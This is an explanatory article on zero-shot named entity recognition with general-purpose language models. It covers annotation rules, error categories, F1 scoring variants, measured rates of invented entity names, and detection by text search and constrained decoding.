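# Hallucinated entities in zero-shot named entity recognition, and why general-purpose language models fail on specialist text

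## Named entity recognition and the kinds of error it allows

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each by type. The types are usually person, organisation and place in news, but may be drug, gene, disease or climate model in specialist text. The task is part of information extraction, the branch of language processing that turns prose into structured records. The term "named entity" dates from the sixth Message Understanding Conference, an evaluation campaign of the 1990s. For many years, developers have usually built systems by training them on text labelled by hand.

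A general-purpose large language model (one built for many tasks and used without further training, such as a GPT, Gemini or Gemma model) can attempt named entity recognition from a written instruction, with no labelled text. This is most appealing in medicine and other specialist fields, where labelling takes an expert's time and labelled collections are few. The model sometimes mistakenly returns a name that does not occur in the text, but far more often it picks out the wrong words, gives the right words the wrong type or leaves names out, especially where the labels follow specialist rules.

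### Mentions, spans, types and the rules behind them

In a task with two entity types, disease and drug, a human annotator might be given this constructed sentence: "Two patients with variant CJD and one with GSS received quinacrine, then doxycycline." CJD (Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease) and GSS (Gerstmann-Sträussler-Scheinker syndrome) are rare, fatal brain diseases. The annotator would mark "variant CJD" and "GSS" as diseases and "quinacrine" and "doxycycline" as drugs. Each marked stretch of text is a mention, its exact start and end are its span, and its label is its entity type. The annotator's labeled mentions form the gold annotation, and a scorer measures a system's output against them.

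A mention is a particular place in a text, so if "GSS" came up again two lines later, that would be another mention of the same disease. Such repeats are common in clinical writing. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) merged repeats within each sentence of a set of Japanese case reports, which reduced 15,119 mentions to 12,919 distinct pairs of label and text. One mention can also contain another. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) give the example of "myeloid PU.1 binding site", which names a stretch of DNA and contains "PU.1", the name of a protein.

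Ordinary English doesn't settle whether the first disease in the constructed sentence is "variant CJD" or just "CJD". Annotators decide by following the annotation guidelines, the written rules on what counts as a mention, where it ends and which type it gets. An outsider could guess some of these rules, but others are close to arbitrary. CoNLL2003, a widely used collection of news text, has four types: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. Under its guidelines, adjectives and other words derived from place names are miscellaneous. Zhan and colleagues point out that the gold type of "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" is therefore miscellaneous, although the Permian is a region.

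Specialist collections have more rules of this sort, and finer ones. *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models* (Volkanovska, 2025) uses climate science texts whose annotators mark the full name of a climate model and the acronym in brackets after it as two separate mentions. They mark "GCM", for general circulation model, only some of the time, usually when the surrounding words narrow it down to a particular model. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2025) uses RareDis, a collection that separates rare diseases from other diseases by how common they are, and signs, which a doctor can observe, from symptoms, which only the patient can report. The Japanese case reports have 113 types, some of which differ only in whether a finding concerns the patient or somebody else.

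Experts who know the rules still disagree. Agreement between the RareDis annotators averaged 83.5%, where 100% would mean identical labels. Gold annotations also contain plain mistakes, and CoNLL2003 had enough that two researchers released a corrected version, CleanCoNLL. An "error" in this field therefore means a difference from the gold annotation, and occasionally the model is right and the annotator is wrong.

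### Labelling a given text and writing a new one

A trained extractor is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples from the target dataset. Often it is a small encoder from the family of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a system works. Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. A small classifier then uses each vector to calculate a probability for every permitted label, and the system picks the most probable one. In the common tagging scheme, B marks the beginning of a mention, I marks a token inside one and O marks a token outside all mentions, so "variant" gets B-disease, "CJD" gets I-disease and "and" gets O. Other extractors score whole spans instead of single tokens.

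Either way, the extractor attaches labels to positions in the input. An extractor of this kind can mislabel "patients" as a disease, but it cannot return "kuru", another brain disease, from a sentence that does not contain the word, or use a label outside its list.

A general-purpose model receives the instruction and the sentence as a prompt and writes its answer as new text, one token at a time, choosing each token from its whole vocabulary. It usually copies names from the sentence, but nothing in the process forces it to, so the answer can contain a word that was never in the input.

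The mismatch between labelling and writing also makes the form of the answer a practical problem. Wang and colleagues first considered asking GPT-3 for one label per word, but found that it had difficulty matching the length of the sentence. They had it copy out the sentence instead, with marker symbols around each name. Zhan and colleagues compared five forms of answer. In two, the model copies the sentence and puts brackets or tags around the names. The other three are lists in JSON, a standard format for structured data: one groups the names by type, one adds a number for each occurrence, and one gives the position of the first and last character. A list grouped by type doesn't show whether "PU.1" refers to the free-standing name or the one inside the name of the binding site.

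Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning methods differ in how much labelled text they use and where they use it. In zero-shot work, the model receives instructions but no labelled examples of the task. In few-shot work, the prompt also contains a handful of examples, each an input text with its correct answer; Volkanovska used three to five. These examples affect only the response to that prompt and leave the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, developers run the model on many labelled examples and adjust its internal parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the gold answer.

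A zero-shot prompt can still depend on labelled text. Xi and colleagues wrote zero-shot prompts for GPT-4o that defined each entity type and warned against frequent mistakes, such as reporting an ordinary disease as a rare one. The prompts count as zero-shot because they contain no examples, but Xi and colleagues had observed those mistakes on labelled validation documents. A user with no labelled text would not have had this list of mistakes.

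Fine-tuning can also turn a general-purpose model into a trained extractor that still generates its answers as text. Such a model could invent a name, but Zhan and colleagues found no names from outside the text, and no labels from outside the allowed list, among the errors of a Llama model they had fine-tuned on CoNLL2003.

### What "hallucination" refers to

Hallucination is a broad term in research on language models. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, divides it into intrinsic hallucination, where the output contradicts the source, and extrinsic, where the output adds something the source does not contain. Researchers working on named entities also use the term but do not agree on its meaning, and two senses are most common.

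In the narrow sense, used by Zhan and colleagues, a hallucinated entity is a name that does not appear in the input text. In the broad sense, it is any false positive, meaning anything the model reports as a name of the requested type that the annotators did not. Wang and colleagues mean roughly this when they describe a strong inclination to label non-entities as entities. In their example, the prompt asks for locations in a headline about a rare Hendrix song, and GPT-3 marks "Hendrix", which appears in the headline but is not a location. Xi and colleagues likewise use "spurious hallucinations" for outputs that match nothing in the gold annotation. These included "fatigue" and "nausea", symptoms that the annotators had judged out of scope.

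"Hallucination" can also mean a label outside the permitted set, as in Volkanovska, who includes misspelt labels such as "climate-impats". *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) uses the word for codes that do not exist in SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of medical concepts. Entity linking is a related task in which the model attaches a catalogue code to each mention. In one of the paper's tests, the models received the correct spans in advance, so the mentions were real and only the codes could be made up.

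The definition of hallucination can change its reported rate by a factor of a hundred. In *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) counted 585 errors by GPT-3.5 on a Chinese general-domain dataset, using a plain zero-shot prompt. Of these, 3 were names absent from the text and 334 were words from the text that overlapped no gold mention. Hallucinations make up about 0.5% of the errors if only the first group counts, and 58% if both do.

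### Eight categories of error

Those counts use eight categories that Xie and colleagues introduced and Zhan and colleagues later adopted. Here "OOD" means outside the label set or outside the input text, rather than the usual "out of distribution", and the "O" in "Completely-O" is the tag for a word that is not part of any name. The table gives each category a plainer term and an example from the constructed sentence.

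| Term in Xie and colleagues | Plain term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD type | invented label | the type is not in the permitted set | "quinacrine" as antimalarial |
| Wrong type | wrong type | right span, wrong label from the permitted set | "quinacrine" as disease |
| Contain gold | boundary error | the predicted span encloses a gold mention | "one with GSS" as disease |
| Contained by gold | boundary error | the predicted span lies inside a gold mention | "CJD" as disease |
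| Overlap with gold | boundary error | the spans overlap, but neither encloses the other | "CJD and one" as disease |
| Completely-O | spurious mention | words from the text that overlap no gold mention | "patients" as disease |
| OOD mention | invented mention | a name that does not occur in the text | "kuru" as disease |
| Omitted mention | missed mention | a gold mention that the model did not return | nothing for "GSS" |

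A user can detect invented labels without any gold annotation by checking them against the list of permitted types, and invented mentions by searching for them in the input text. However, Volkanovska found models returning "WRF-UCM" where the text had "WRF - UCM", with spaces around the hyphen, and an exact-string search would wrongly count that name as invented. The other kinds of error are defined only relative to the annotators' labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that part of their large count of spurious mentions may come from incomplete annotation, in which case some of those mentions are names the annotators missed.

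The scheme also lacks a category for a prediction whose boundary and type are both wrong. Xi and colleagues include one among their six classes, which are correct, boundary, type, boundary plus type, spurious and missed. However, their spurious class covers every prediction that shares no word with a gold mention, so "patients" and "kuru" would both fall into it.

Volkanovska divides wrong predictions into four classes according to whether the span and the label are valid. A valid label on a span that the annotators did not mark counts as a "possible candidate", a class that would include "CJD", "patients" and "kuru" alike. Percentages of "spurious" output from different studies therefore cannot be compared until someone has checked what each class contains.

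### Precision, recall and F1

Most published results reduce all of this to a single number. Precision is the share of a model's predictions that are right. Recall is the share of gold mentions that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is easier to calculate by hand as twice the number of correct predictions divided by the combined number of predictions and gold mentions.

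Suppose a model reads the constructed sentence and returns five items:

| Model output | Gold annotation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| doxycycline, drug | doxycycline, drug | correct |
| CJD, disease | variant CJD, disease | boundary error |
| quinacrine, disease | quinacrine, drug | wrong type |
| patients, disease | none | spurious mention |
| kuru, disease | none | invented mention |
| none | GSS, disease | missed mention |

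Under strict matching, a prediction is correct only if its span and type exactly match the gold annotation. Here only "doxycycline" is correct, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 / (5 + 4) = 2/9, or about 0.22. Three gold mentions count as missed in the recall score, but the model missed only "GSS" entirely. It gave "variant CJD" the wrong boundary and "quinacrine" the wrong type.

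If the scorer counts the prediction with the boundary error as correct, there are two correct predictions instead of one. Precision becomes 2/5, recall 2/4 and F1 4/9, or about 0.44, which is double the earlier F1 for the same output. Real evaluations can show shifts of nearly this size. Han and colleagues tested the general-purpose model Gemma-3-27B, without training, on the Japanese case reports. Its F1 was 0.167 when they required identical text and 0.319 when they accepted partial matches.

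Lenient matching has no single definition. *An in-depth evaluation of federated learning on biomedical natural language processing* counts any overlap between the boundaries of the predicted and gold entities as a lenient match. Han and colleagues require the same label and accept a prediction if one of the two strings contains the other. These rules can give different results for the same prediction. In an example from *Learning to Recognize Phenotype Candidates in the Auto-Immune Literature Using SVM Re-Ranking*, a system marks "median cleft lip" where the annotators marked "cleft lip/palate". The prediction matches under the overlap rule, but it would not under Han and colleagues' rule because neither string contains the other.

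Some evaluations relax the entity types instead. The review *Named Entity Recognition and Relation Detection for Biomedical Information Extraction* describes scorers who merge DNA, RNA and protein into one class. Evaluation criteria already varied in 2006, when Tsai, Wu and colleagues compared two major biomedical evaluations in *Various criteria in the evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition*. The two differed in how annotators labelled the text and how scorers judged matches.

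People usually defend lenient matching by arguing that a system with a slightly wrong boundary has mostly found the core of the name. This is often true. Returning "CJD" for "variant CJD" is acceptable in a search index but not in a count of cases, because variant CJD, which people caught from cattle with BSE, is a different diagnosis from the more common sporadic form. Partial credit can also hide the error when a system splits one name into two entities. Han and colleagues describe a model that split the Japanese tissue name "superficial dermis" into "dermis", labelled as tissue, and "superficial layer", labelled as a spatial concept. Their lenient rule can give credit for "dermis".

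Strict matching has a weakness when models generate their answers as text, because the score depends on what the output must include. When Zhan and colleagues required exact character positions, eight fine-tuned models averaged an F1 of 61.62 (out of 100) on CoNLL2003. The same answers averaged 92.41 when only the text and label had to match. The models had found the names but miscounted the characters, usually by three or fewer. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the text and label within each sentence, and they caution that their figures are not conventional span-level accuracy.

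With more than one entity type, a scorer also has to decide how to combine the results. Micro-averaging pools all predictions before computing F1, which gives the 2/9 above. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each type and takes the mean. In the constructed example, the model identified no diseases correctly, so its F1 for diseases is 0. It returned one of the two drugs and no incorrect ones, so its F1 for drugs is 2/3. The macro average is therefore 1/3, which is 1.5 times the micro average. Macro-averaging gives a rare type the same weight as a common one, which matters in collections with many rare types.

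None of these variants separates an invented name from a misplaced boundary under strict matching. If the model had returned "scrapie", a disease of sheep, instead of "CJD", its output would contain two diseases that the sentence never mentions, but F1 would still be 2/9. Leaving out either "kuru" or "CJD" would raise F1 to 1/4, even though "CJD" is one word short of the right answer and "kuru" would add to the record a disease that neither patient group had.

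## How models invent names, how often, and how to catch it

A general-purpose model could plausibly list kuru among the diseases in the constructed sentence about CJD and GSS, even though the sentence does not mention it. All three are prion diseases, and texts that name two of them often name the third.

### Copying from the text and recalling from training

At each step of its answer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, usually among the most probable. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with t₁, t₂ and so on for its tokens:

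P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Every factor depends on the prompt, the answer so far and the trained parameters. Suppose the answer already contains "variant CJD, GSS". The input sentence makes it likely that the list ends there, but patterns learned from the training text raise the probability of "kuru". The model combines both influences into one probability for each possible next token. Once the first token of "kuru" is in the answer, the rest of the word is very likely to follow.

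Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, had GPT models extract drugs and the diseases they cause from medical abstracts. One title reported swelling in two patients on long-term treatment with an "angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor", a class of blood pressure drugs. The model returned "Lisinopril", one drug in that class. Lisinopril does cause this kind of swelling, but the title does not specify which drug the two patients took. Caufield and colleagues found such inventions generally infrequent but give no count.

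Models invent identifiers far more often when the text contains none to copy. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had three models extract vulnerability identifiers, the standard codes for known software flaws, from reports on cyberattacks. The reports contain these codes, and at least 99.7% of the extracted identifiers that were scored as wrong still appeared in the report. Doctors' notes don't contain SNOMED CT codes, so a model without a catalogue to consult has to produce them from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes from GPT-5.2 and two Claude models did not exist. Many of these had the right general form but failed a simple test, because their last digit, which should be a checksum of the others, was wrong.

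### Questions that presuppose an answer

The instruction "list the diseases" implies that the text mentions at least one. If it mentions none, the correct answer is an empty list. A direct test of whether this wording leads models to invent names would give a model the same instruction for matched texts with and without a disease. The closest published evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

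Xie and colleagues tried a prompt that asks for one entity type at a time, in a running dialogue. Compared with a plain prompt that asked for all types at once, it raised the number of invented mentions from 14 to 32 on Chinese technical reports from nuclear power plants, and from 3 to 36 on Chinese news. The nuclear dataset has 401 test sentences and seven entity types, which makes 2,807 questions, but only 540 gold mentions. The right answer to at least four in five questions was an empty list, which the prompt explicitly allowed.

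The presupposition may have caused this rise, but pressure to name something should also produce more spurious mentions. These fell instead, from 439 to 406 on the plant reports and from 334 to 220 on the news. The dialogue also kept all the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, so the model could draw on those as well as the sentence.

Models struggle when there is nothing to find. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023) attributes much of language models' weak performance on easy examples to false positives in sentences without a gold mention. In one case, a model labelled "die" as a person in a sentence about a Roman soldier who "died 5th century AD". The model mislabelled a form of a word in the text rather than bringing in a name from elsewhere.

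In the SNOMED experiments, models either chose which mentions to code or had to supply a code for every span on a list. The share of non-existent codes was modestly higher with the list for all three models, rising from 13.6% to 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.9% to 13.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. With the list, a model could not skip terms it did not know. But every listed span had a valid code, so the models cannot have invented codes there because no right answer existed.

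### How often models invent names

The most detailed counts come from two studies of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's later models have long surpassed. Xie and colleagues tested the plain and type-by-type prompts, as well as a combined method that gave the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence, sampled five answers and kept the names that appeared in more than half of them. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on English text using the same eight error categories.

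| Text | Method | Invented mentions | All errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese news | plain prompt | 3 | 585 | 0.5% |
| Chinese news | one type at a time | 36 | 530 | 6.8% |
| Chinese news | grammatical help and voting | 10 | 444 | 2.3% |
| Nuclear plant reports | plain prompt | 14 | 800 | 1.8% |
| Nuclear plant reports | one type at a time | 32 | 767 | 4.2% |
| Nuclear plant reports | grammatical help and voting | 14 | 603 | 2.3% |
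| Molecular biology | types first, then names (ChatIE) | 2 | 910 | 0.2% |
| Molecular biology | one type at a time, with grammatical help (SALLM) | 0 | 748 | 0% |
| Molecular biology | examples labelled by the model itself (SILLM) | 0 | 2,041 | 0% |
| Molecular biology | four cooperating model roles (CMAS) | 0 | 519 | 0% |

The paper by Wang and colleagues is inconsistent about which dataset its error counts come from. The main text names WNUT-17, a general-domain dataset, but the caption of the error table, the matching figure and the appendix all name GENIA, a collection of molecular biology abstracts. GENIA is almost certainly right. The table also shows that a method that rarely invents mentions can still produce labels outside the permitted list. ChatIE invented only 2 mentions but produced 91 such labels, a tenth of its errors.

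SALLM builds on Xie and colleagues' method of asking about one entity type at a time, so this method does not always lead models to invent names. The studies differ in language, subject and version of GPT-3.5, and no one has separated the effects of these differences.

Weaker models can do much worse. In *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, He, Moldenhauer and colleagues (2025) worked with the records of US veterans with cancers such as lymphoma. They ruled out OpenAI's models to avoid sending sensitive notes to the company's servers. They tried two downloadable models instead, Google's FLAN-T5 and Meta's Llama 2, without further training. Llama 2 had trouble following the instructions. FLAN-T5 found only 16 of 137 mentions of performance status (a rating of how well a patient manages daily life) and 263 of 1,347 diagnoses. A review of a sample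 of its errors showed that it tended to make up snippets that were not in the notes.

He and colleagues suggest that FLAN-T5 was trained on too little clinical text, but they did not test this or report how many snippets the model made up. They gave up on language models and wrote extraction rules by hand. Their experience is still relevant to hospitals with similar data restrictions, which may have to choose among models small enough to run on their own computers.

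*SEER* (2025) reports hallucination rates for small models on the related task of finding the words in a conversation that express an emotion. With a basic prompt, 16.3% of the spans Phi4-mini returned did not occur in the text, even ignoring case and punctuation. The rates for two small Llama models were 15.2% and 12.3%. Models tested with another prompt design had rates of 5% or less. Emotion spans are usually longer than names and give a model more chances to miscopy a word, so the rates for names may well be lower.

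The most recent figures come from Qian (October 2026). Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, read full-length reports on cyberattacks, and two other language models judged a sample of 360 of their outputs. Only 1.2% of the false positives had no support in the text, while about two-thirds were names that the report mentions as background to the attack it describes. The search for support was deliberately lenient, so 1.2% is a lower bound. The sample did not include GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, but a separate automatic search found that 99.7% of its false vulnerability identifiers occurred in the reports, about the same as for the two cheaper models.

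### Shares of errors, predictions and documents

The 1.2% is a share of false positives, and the percentages in the table above are shares of all errors, including missed mentions. Neither measures how many of the returned names are invented or how many documents contain an invented name.

For the nuclear plant reports, the published figures are enough to work out all three rates. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 made 800 errors. Of these, 65 were missed mentions, which leaves 735 wrong predictions. There were 540 gold mentions and F1 was 27.85%. If c is the number of correct predictions, then

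0.2785 = 2c / (c + 735 + 540)

This gives c ≈ 206, so the model returned about 941 names. The 14 invented mentions are 1.8% of the errors and 1.5% of the predictions, and they affect at most 14 of the 401 sentences, or 3.5%. The same calculation for the type-by-type prompt gives 4.2% of errors, 3.2% of predictions and up to 8% of sentences.

Longer documents are more likely to contain at least one invented name. In *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025) used 90 clinical cases with 2,855 gold mentions, or about 32 per case. If a model returned 32 names per case and each had an independent 1.5% chance of being invented, 38% of cases would contain at least one invention (1 − 0.985³²). Inventions probably cluster in difficult documents, which would lower this figure. Even so, a rate that looks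 negligible per name can leave a reviewer with a large share of the files to correct.

The hallucination rate also depends on how repeated items are counted. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own mentions, 10.9% of all the SNOMED codes it returned did not exist. Counting each distinct code once raises the figure to 24.9%, because real codes were often repeated while most invented ones were rare.

High precision does not rule out invented names. Del Moral-González and colleagues used two evaluations, and invented names could not lower precision in either. One looked for each gold mention in the model's answer, so a name that was in neither the text nor the gold annotation could not affect the score. Llama 2 reached a precision of 98.6% in this evaluation, with a recall of 8.4%. The other started from the model's answer but dropped every name that was not in the document. Studies that do report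 inventions may use other terms for them. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) calls them "unmentioned spans" and distinguishes them from "unannotated spans", which are in the text.

### Searching the text for every returned name

*LMDX* (2023), a system for extracting fields from documents, uses its output format to catch invented values. The model must give each value with the identifier of the text segment it came from. The program discards the value if the segment does not exist or its text does not match the value.

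Searching for the exact string is too strict because capitalization, spacing and line breaks often differ between the text and the answer, especially when the text comes from a PDF. Qian also checked whether the sentences that models quoted as evidence occurred in the report. In a trial on 30 reports, the match rate was 4.6%, largely because line breaks had split sentences. Treating line breaks as spaces raised it to 22%.

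It is therefore best to search in stages. The program looks for the exact string first, then for a normalised version, with lower-case letters, single spaces and uniform hyphens in both the text and the answer. It should match whole words only. Normalising has risks of its own, since lower-casing turns ALL, the abbreviation for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, into an ordinary word that occurs in almost every document. For short abbreviations the match should stay case-sensitive. Whatever fails both searches needs a decision, and the right decision varies:

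| Model output | Wording in the text | Result of an exact search | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRF-UCM | WRF - UCM | not found | accept after normalising |
| Dysuria (painful urination) | dysuria | not found | remove the added explanation |
| die | died | found inside a longer word | reject by matching whole words |
| Si | silicon | not found | accept if the task allows synonyms |
| Spearphishing Link | malicious hyperlink in the email attachment | not found | leave to a reviewer |
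| Lisinopril | angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor | not found | reject |

The last three outputs all replace the wording of the text with something the model learned in training. *Structured information extraction from complex scientific text with fine-tuned large language models* (2022) counts "Si" for "silicon" as correct because both name the same element. "Spearphishing Link" is the standard name for a technique that the report describes in its own words, and Qian found that models regularly return such names. This helps users who want standard names but not those who need the exact span. "Lisinopril" adds a fact that the source does not contain, but a string search flags it in the same way as the other two.

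When a model silently corrects a spelling, finding the name in the source text takes an approximate search. A program can compare the two spellings by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If a note has "quinicrine" and the model returns "quinacrine", the distance is 1. In a long word, a distance of 1 or 2 usually indicates a typing error, but BRCA1 and BRCA2 are also one character apart, and they are different genes. Approximate matches are reasonable suggestions for long names but unsafe for codes, gene symbols and short abbreviations. When the program accepts an approximate match, it should store the original spelling beside the corrected one.

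The model's own comments cannot replace the search. In the clinical cases, the Mixtral model ended a list of procedures with a note that some "could be part of a general clinical workup" and that it had included them for completeness. Most of the listed procedures, including the MRI and the renal ultrasound, are also in the gold annotation, even though the note reads like an admission that the model invented them.

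### Finding the position of a repeated name

A string search can confirm that a name appears in the text, but not which occurrence the model labelled. If "GSS" occurs three times and the model returns it once, the program can mark the first occurrence or all of them. Del Moral-González and colleagues marked every occurrence. This works for a name that always has the same meaning, but not for an abbreviation that stands for a disease in one line and an organisation in another.

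Asking the model for character positions works poorly because models count characters badly. The SNOMED study compared this with asking for the name and its occurrence number, so that "hypertension, 3" means the third "hypertension" in the note. A program then finds the position. F1 rose from 2.6% with character positions to 61.2% with occurrence numbers for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 16.3% to 55.4% for GPT-5.2. The gold annotation came partly from the research team's own commercial software, but that applies equally to both formats. Occurrence numbers also make some errors detectable, such as when a model reports the fifth "GSS" in a text that contains only three.

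### Constrained decoding

A string search removes inventions after the model has written them. Constrained decoding prevents them by changing the choice of each token. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general method, a checking program tests every token in the vocabulary at every step. It assigns the token a value m of 1 if the answer would still satisfy the rules with that token added, and 0 if not. The software multiplies the model's probabilities by these values and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

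new probability of token j = mⱼpⱼ / (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ)

Suppose every name must be a continuous stretch of the input. When the model starts a name, "kuru" gets a probability of zero because it does not appear in the constructed sentence. After "variant", the model can continue with "CJD" or end the name, but it cannot write "variant GSS".

Ordinary structured output, which many model providers offer, does not do this. It guarantees valid JSON with the right fields, but the text inside a field can still be anything. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method called LogitMatch, which restricts the model's tokens only inside the field that holds the name.

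LogitMatch still leaves the program to work out which occurrence of a repeated name the model's output refers to. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) avoids this problem by making the model reproduce the whole input with tags around the names. The rules allow only the next piece of the input or a permitted tag, so the position of every name is known and the model cannot invent mentions or labels. Earlier systems such as GENRE and iNERD also restricted a model to copying, but they needed fine-tuning and worked token by token, which is awkward because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. The newer method compares the underlying bytes, so it allows any valid split.

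All these methods require control over the token probabilities. Someone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but a customer of a commercial service usually does not and must search the text afterwards instead.

A constraint can also turn one kind of error into another. If the model has already started a list item and "kuru" is forbidden, its probability passes to the permitted tokens, and the item may end up as "patients". That replaces an invented mention with a spurious one, which no string search will flag. The SNOMED study shows the same effect on a related task. When a search tool gave the models five real codes to choose from for each mention, invented codes nearly disappeared, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each Claude model. But far more of the codes were wrong, and F1 for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 22.6%.

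Neither string search nor constrained decoding can detect a real word with the wrong type, a boundary in the wrong place or a name the model left out. On the nuclear plant reports, a perfect filter would have removed all 14 names that GPT-3.5 invented with the plain prompt, raising F1 from 27.9% to 28.1% by the calculation above.

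## Real words wrongly labelled, and names missed

On the nuclear plant reports, nearly all of GPT-3.5's errors involved words that were in the text. It labelled words that were not names, gave some names the wrong type or boundary, and missed others.

### An error count on climate and biodiversity papers

Volkanovska studied such errors in scientific papers by running 7,762 prompts on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The climate texts have 13 entity types, including hazards, greenhouse gases and climate models. The biodiversity texts have six: organism, phenomena, matter, environment, quality and location. Each prompt contained three to five examples, chosen at random or for their similarity to the sentence being labelled. For the prompts in the error analysis, average F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. The models would probably have done no better without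 examples.

Volkanovska sorts errors into four classes. "Possible candidates", mentioned earlier, are permitted labels on spans that the annotators did not mark. "Sources of confusion" are wrong types. The other two classes are for invented labels, which are a "new category" when the span is a gold mention and "pure noise" when it is not. Each distinct pair of name and label counts once, however often a model repeats the error.

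Invented labels were rare for every model on both sets of papers. On the biodiversity papers, GPT-4o and the larger Llama put none on gold spans and only four on other spans. The two smaller models invented six labels for gold spans and more than 15 for another 56 spans, including combinations such as "organism (quality)". The smaller models also invented more labels than the larger ones on the climate papers, where some labels mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters, so they looked right on screen but did not match the permitted label. Possible candidates far outnumbered invented labels.

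### Spurious mentions

"GCM" was among the words the models most often labelled as a climate model where the annotators had not. The annotators did mark it in "NASA / GIS GCM", where the surrounding words identify a particular model. A system that labels every "GCM" will therefore be wrong in some sentences. All four models also labelled "random forests", a general machine-learning method, as a climate model.

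In the biodiversity papers, some of the possible candidates look like names that the annotators missed, such as "guinea pig" and "termites" as organisms. Others are plain mistakes, including people and organisations labelled as organisms. The number of possible candidates fell when Volkanovska added the gold spans from the training documents to the comparison, because some words counted as spurious were annotated as names in those documents, though usually with a different type.

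Financial news produces similar errors. Lu and Huo (2025), in *Financial Named Entity Recognition*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and a smaller version of each on a collection of 201 articles with three types: person, organisation and location. They then sorted the failures by hand:

| Failure | Share | Example | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name misread in its context | 31.3% | "Johnson Brothers", a company, as a person | mostly wrong type |
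| Pronouns and generic terms | 26.3% | "German car makers" as an organisation | spurious mention |
| Words for nationality | 10.3% | "British" as a location | spurious mention |
| Implied entities | 10.7% | "Google Maps" as an organisation | spurious mention |
| Names left out or cut short | 21.4% | "NYSE" not recognised | missed mention or boundary error |

Nearly half of these failures are spurious mentions. The models labelled "Google Maps" and "iPhone" as organisations because each product name is associated with the company behind it. The label set has no type for products, so the models should have left them unlabelled. Llama 3.1 often made this kind of error when prompted to reason step by step.

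How a mistake is classified also depends on the permitted types. Labelling "British" as a location is a spurious mention in this collection, which has no type for nationalities. The same answer would be a wrong type in CoNLL2003, where words derived from place names are labelled miscellaneous.

### Wrong types

Some entity types depend on what a thing does rather than what it is called, and a model can find every such name and still mislabel most of them. In *IntLawNER*, Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026) built a collection of international law texts by having Claude Opus 4.6 label the sentences and a human annotator correct the labels. One of the seven types covers the standing rules a court adopts for itself, such as the Rules of Court of the International Court of Justice, and another covers references to decisions in particular cases. The two appear in similar sentences, and Claude systematically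 confused them. Its F1 for court rules was 0.044, although it had the same definitions and guidelines as the human annotator.

Treaties and non-binding instruments are similarly hard to tell apart by title. A document called a "declaration" is a treaty if it binds the states that concluded it, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not binding, so it belongs to a different type.

When a task covers only one entity type, an entity of another type that the model extracts by mistake counts as a spurious mention. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025) extracted drugs, diseases and symptoms as three separate tasks. One false positive in the symptom task was "sepsis", which is a diagnosis. One in the drug task came from "bilateral injected sclera", where "injected" means bloodshot and the sclera is the white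 of the eye.

Wrong entity types also persist after fine-tuning. They made up 38.2% of the errors made by the fine-tuned Llama model that Zhan and colleagues tested on CoNLL2003.

### Boundary errors

Long names give a model more places to end a label too early. In a headline about a Minnesota road development, Lu and Huo found that a model had labelled only "St. Paul" as the location, but the annotators had marked "St. Paul waterfront Shepard Road".

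Guidelines can also require annotators to split one phrase but keep a similar one whole. In the international law texts, "Article 38, paragraph 5, of the Rules of Court" is two mentions, a provision and the instrument that contains it. But a case citation, which often runs to more than 30 tokens, is a single mention even if it includes the names of two countries, the stage of the proceedings, a volume and a page number. Skura and colleagues report that the annotator corrected only the boundary of 289 mentions and only the label of 201.

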